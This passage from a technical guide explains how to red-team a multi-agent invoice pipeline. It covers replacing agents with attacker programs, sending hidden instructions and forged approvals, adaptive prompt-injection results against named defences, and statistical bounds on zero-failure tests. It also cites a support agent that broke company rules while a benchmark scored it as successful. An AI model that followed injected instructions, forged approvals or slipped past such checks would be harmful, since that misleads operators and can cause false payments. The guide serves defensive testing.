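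1. Build a copy with the same roles, network rules and policy check, but with a fake bank and invented suppliers. No credential in the copy should work on the real systems.
2. Replace the mail reader with a program the testers control, running in the mail reader's virtual machine with its credentials.
3. Try to contact every component on the map, including those the mail reader should be unable to reach.
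4. Send the other agents false data, false approvals and hidden instructions through every open channel.
5. Request forbidden actions, both directly and through other agents.
6. Restore the copy and repeat with the next agent, until all six have had a turn.

*TAMAS* (2025), a set of attack tests for multi-agent systems, uses a milder version that rewrites only one agent's system prompt. Unlike a program the testers control, a model with a malicious prompt may refuse the attack or carry it out badly. Messages meant to persuade other agents take more skill to write, so a person or a strong model should write them.

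Six agents also form 15 pairs. The testers should replace both members of a pair at once if one fault could compromise both.

Testers who are short of time can start with the connections where an attack would do the most damage. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) inserted the same kind of false information at each connection in turn. In a simulated customer service team, the most damaging fifth of the connections accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a fully connected group, where agents could check a claim against other sources. The simple calculation given earlier, which ignored such checking, made full connection look worst. A developer therefore has to test the actual pipeline, because its layout alone does not determine how well it contains an attack.

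### What to record

The testers should keep three results apart.

| Result | Where the evidence comes from | Invented example for the mail reader |
|---|---|---|
| What it reached | Logs of the systems it tried to contact | The ledger refused all 50 connections |
| Whom it persuaded | Other agents' decisions with and without the false message | The reviewer approved 31 of 40 false invoices |
| What was carried out | The fake bank's record of payments | No money moved |

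How often agents make an attacker's calls can differ widely from how often the full attack succeeds. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against attacks through third-party tools. For three kinds of attack, agents still made the attacker's calls more than 80% of the time, but the full attack succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases. A tester who recorded only the calls would have concluded that the defence barely worked.

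Tests that check only the final outcome can miss failures too. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's support agent. In 30 of them, the agent broke the company's rules by restoring a customer's line after reading that the contract had ended. The benchmark still scored 22 of those runs as successes, because it checked only whether the job ended as expected.

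*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes between an agent recognising an attack, an agent refusing it, an outside program blocking the action, and the system recovering without loss. Only the last two remain reliable once the model is compromised, so a report that the agent refused is weak evidence of containment.

### Grading the attacker

A test result means little unless the testers state what access the attacker started with. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a 2026 paper about agents on scientific supercomputers, grades attackers by their starting access, from being able to write a file the agent will read to controlling another agent. An attack that starts with administrator access shows only an ordinary access-control failure. Three grades are enough for the invoice pipeline.

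| The attacker holds | What the testers do | What should still prevent a false payment |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send emails and publish web pages | Typed messages and the policy check |
| An agent's credentials | Run their own code as that agent, then try its credentials from another machine | Narrow roles, network rules and the policy check |
| The signing key | Produce valid approvals and tokens for any amount | The policy check and the records it reads |

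Weaker attackers are worth testing as well as the strongest one. Safin and colleagues gave their attacker the signing key, so they could not show whether the tokens would stop an attacker without it. *Bounded Agents* tests some of these weaker attackers, who replay old approvals and present expired or used tokens. Its system rejected all of these attempts.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

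Many researchers test a defence against attacks that predate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a model kept rewriting the most successful attacks, and a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports for most of them gave success rates near zero.

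Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the automated search in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, but the result is still a good reason to test with people as well as programs.

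Those 12 defences relied on prompts, training, filters or secret test phrases. None was a policy check or a limit on permissions, so the study provides strong evidence against trusting a model or a filter to recognise attacks, but little evidence about whether containment works.

Newer studies have begun to test containment against attackers who adapt, and the results for a single defence can vary widely with the attacker. Ma and colleagues gave an attacking model six rounds to improve each attack, telling it only how often the attack had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against the PIGuard filter rose from zero to 28%. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter, using a different setup in which the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score.

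Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, did better. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, measured success rates of 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% when they adapted the attack to Progent. They work for a security company that is building tools on the same principle, and they acknowledge that their one adaptive attack may have been weak. Disguising the malicious request as routine seems to have made the agent less likely to carry it out.

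Defences that depend partly on a model's judgement hold up less well. Dai and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks on SafeFlow rose from 12.7% to between 20.9% and 24.5% when the attacker hid the origin of data, split the work among agents or disguised the tools.

Persistence matters as well as skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the number of successes kept rising in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which most real attackers cannot. Even so, a test of 50 attempts could easily miss a weakness that an attacker sending a thousand emails would find.

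The invoice pipeline's testers should receive the design, the policy rules and the result of each attempt, and should have days to revise their attacks. CISA's testers got into the federal agency's Windows systems through phishing, which a fixed list of network attacks would not have included.

### Reading zero failures

Suppose the testers attempt *n* forbidden actions and none is carried out. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

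upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate of containment failure were higher than about 3/*n*, a run of *n* tests with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The first two rows both describe the four-agent experiment, which ran 24 unsafe tasks with three seeds each and recorded no unsafe actions in 72 trials. But when a fixed program forges the approval and ordinary code checks it, rerunning a task with another seed nearly repeats the same trial. Safin and colleagues say their trials were not independent. It is more cautious to count only 24 trials, which gives an upper bound of 11.7% on the rate of unsafe actions.

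Huang applies the same correction to a rule that the telephone company's agent never broke. Counting all 456 runs gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate, but the runs covered only 114 tasks, and counting tasks instead raises the bound to 2.6%.

Adaptive attacks are harder to count as separate trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different person who starts from scratch without the first person's notes. If five such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 45%, and no company will pay for the 299 campaigns needed to lower that bound to 1%.

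A failed attack campaign can be good evidence that the containment holds if the attackers are known to be capable. If a team breaks into 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a sound system as against a weak one. To justify a figure like 90%, someone has to test the team on systems with known weaknesses, such as a copy of the invoice pipeline with the policy check switched off. If the team cannot move the fake bank's money even in that copy, its failure against the full system is little evidence that the check works.

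All these bounds cover only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. If containment holds in all 299 trials in which a hijacked agent submits a wrong account number, the 1% bound applies to wrong account numbers but not to an approved consultant who bills for work never done. Attackers do not pick attacks at random, and they will repeat one that works.

For the policy check, testing each rule at its limits is more useful than repeating similar trials. Testers can request €9,999 and €10,000, use a token one second after it expires, send two requests at once and spread a large payment over several days. In *Bounded Agents*, 23 of 24 attack variants failed. The other succeeded because it was split across sessions and the system tracked only one session at a time.

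### Tests to repeat after a change

Huang notes that changing any component, including the model, its prompt, its tools or its permissions, may change how the agent behaves. If the model is replaced, earlier results on persuasion are weak evidence about the new one, but results on the policy check should carry over as long as the check's code, rules and records stay the same.

| Change | What to repeat |
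|---|---|
| New tool | Search the map from every agent that can call the tool, then send it forbidden requests |
| Wider role | Replace the agent that has the role and try every new permission, alone and combined with the old ones |
| Added memory | Plant a false entry, restart the agents, restore a backup and check whether the entry returns |
| Temporary exception | Test every path the exception opens, then test again after its end date to confirm that it has closed |
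| New model or prompt | Repeat the persuasion tests and count how many genuine invoices the pipeline refuses |

The company can automatically send the fixed requests to the policy check with every software update. A campaign by human attackers costs much more, so the company might reserve it for changes that give any agent a new route to the bank.

### An acceptance list

A finance director, an auditor or anyone else who has to approve a pipeline built by others can ask for evidence on eight points.

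| Point to establish | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The builders know what each agent can reach | A map of agents, tools, stores and credentials, with search results for each agent |
| One compromised agent cannot cause a forbidden action | Logs of refused attempts for every agent, taken from the systems that refused them |
| The last check survives a stolen signing key | Results with validly signed false approvals, and a list of who can edit the records the check reads |
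| The tests could have found a failure | A control run in which the same attack succeeded with the check switched off |
| The attackers adapted | Who they were, what they knew, how long they had and how many separate campaigns they ran |
| The numbers support the claim | The number of independent trials, what counted as one, the failures and the upper bound |
| Ordinary work still gets done | The share of last year's genuine invoices that the pipeline completed and refused |
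| The company can stop and recover | A timed drill, including the removal of a planted memory entry |

The seventh point also matters for security, since staff may bypass a control that blocks too much. The date of the evidence matters on every point, because a test from March does not cover a tool added in June.

If another company runs some of the agents, neither company can test the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies test the combined system together in a shared environment. If a supplier refuses, the buyer should treat the supplier's agent as already compromised and ask for evidence that its own boundaries hold.

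The buyer should also ask for a live demonstration and choose on the day which agent to replace. The builders replace that agent with a program that tries to pay a false account, and the buyer watches the fake bank's record. This is only one trial, but builders who have already run the full test should be able to set up the demonstration within an hour.
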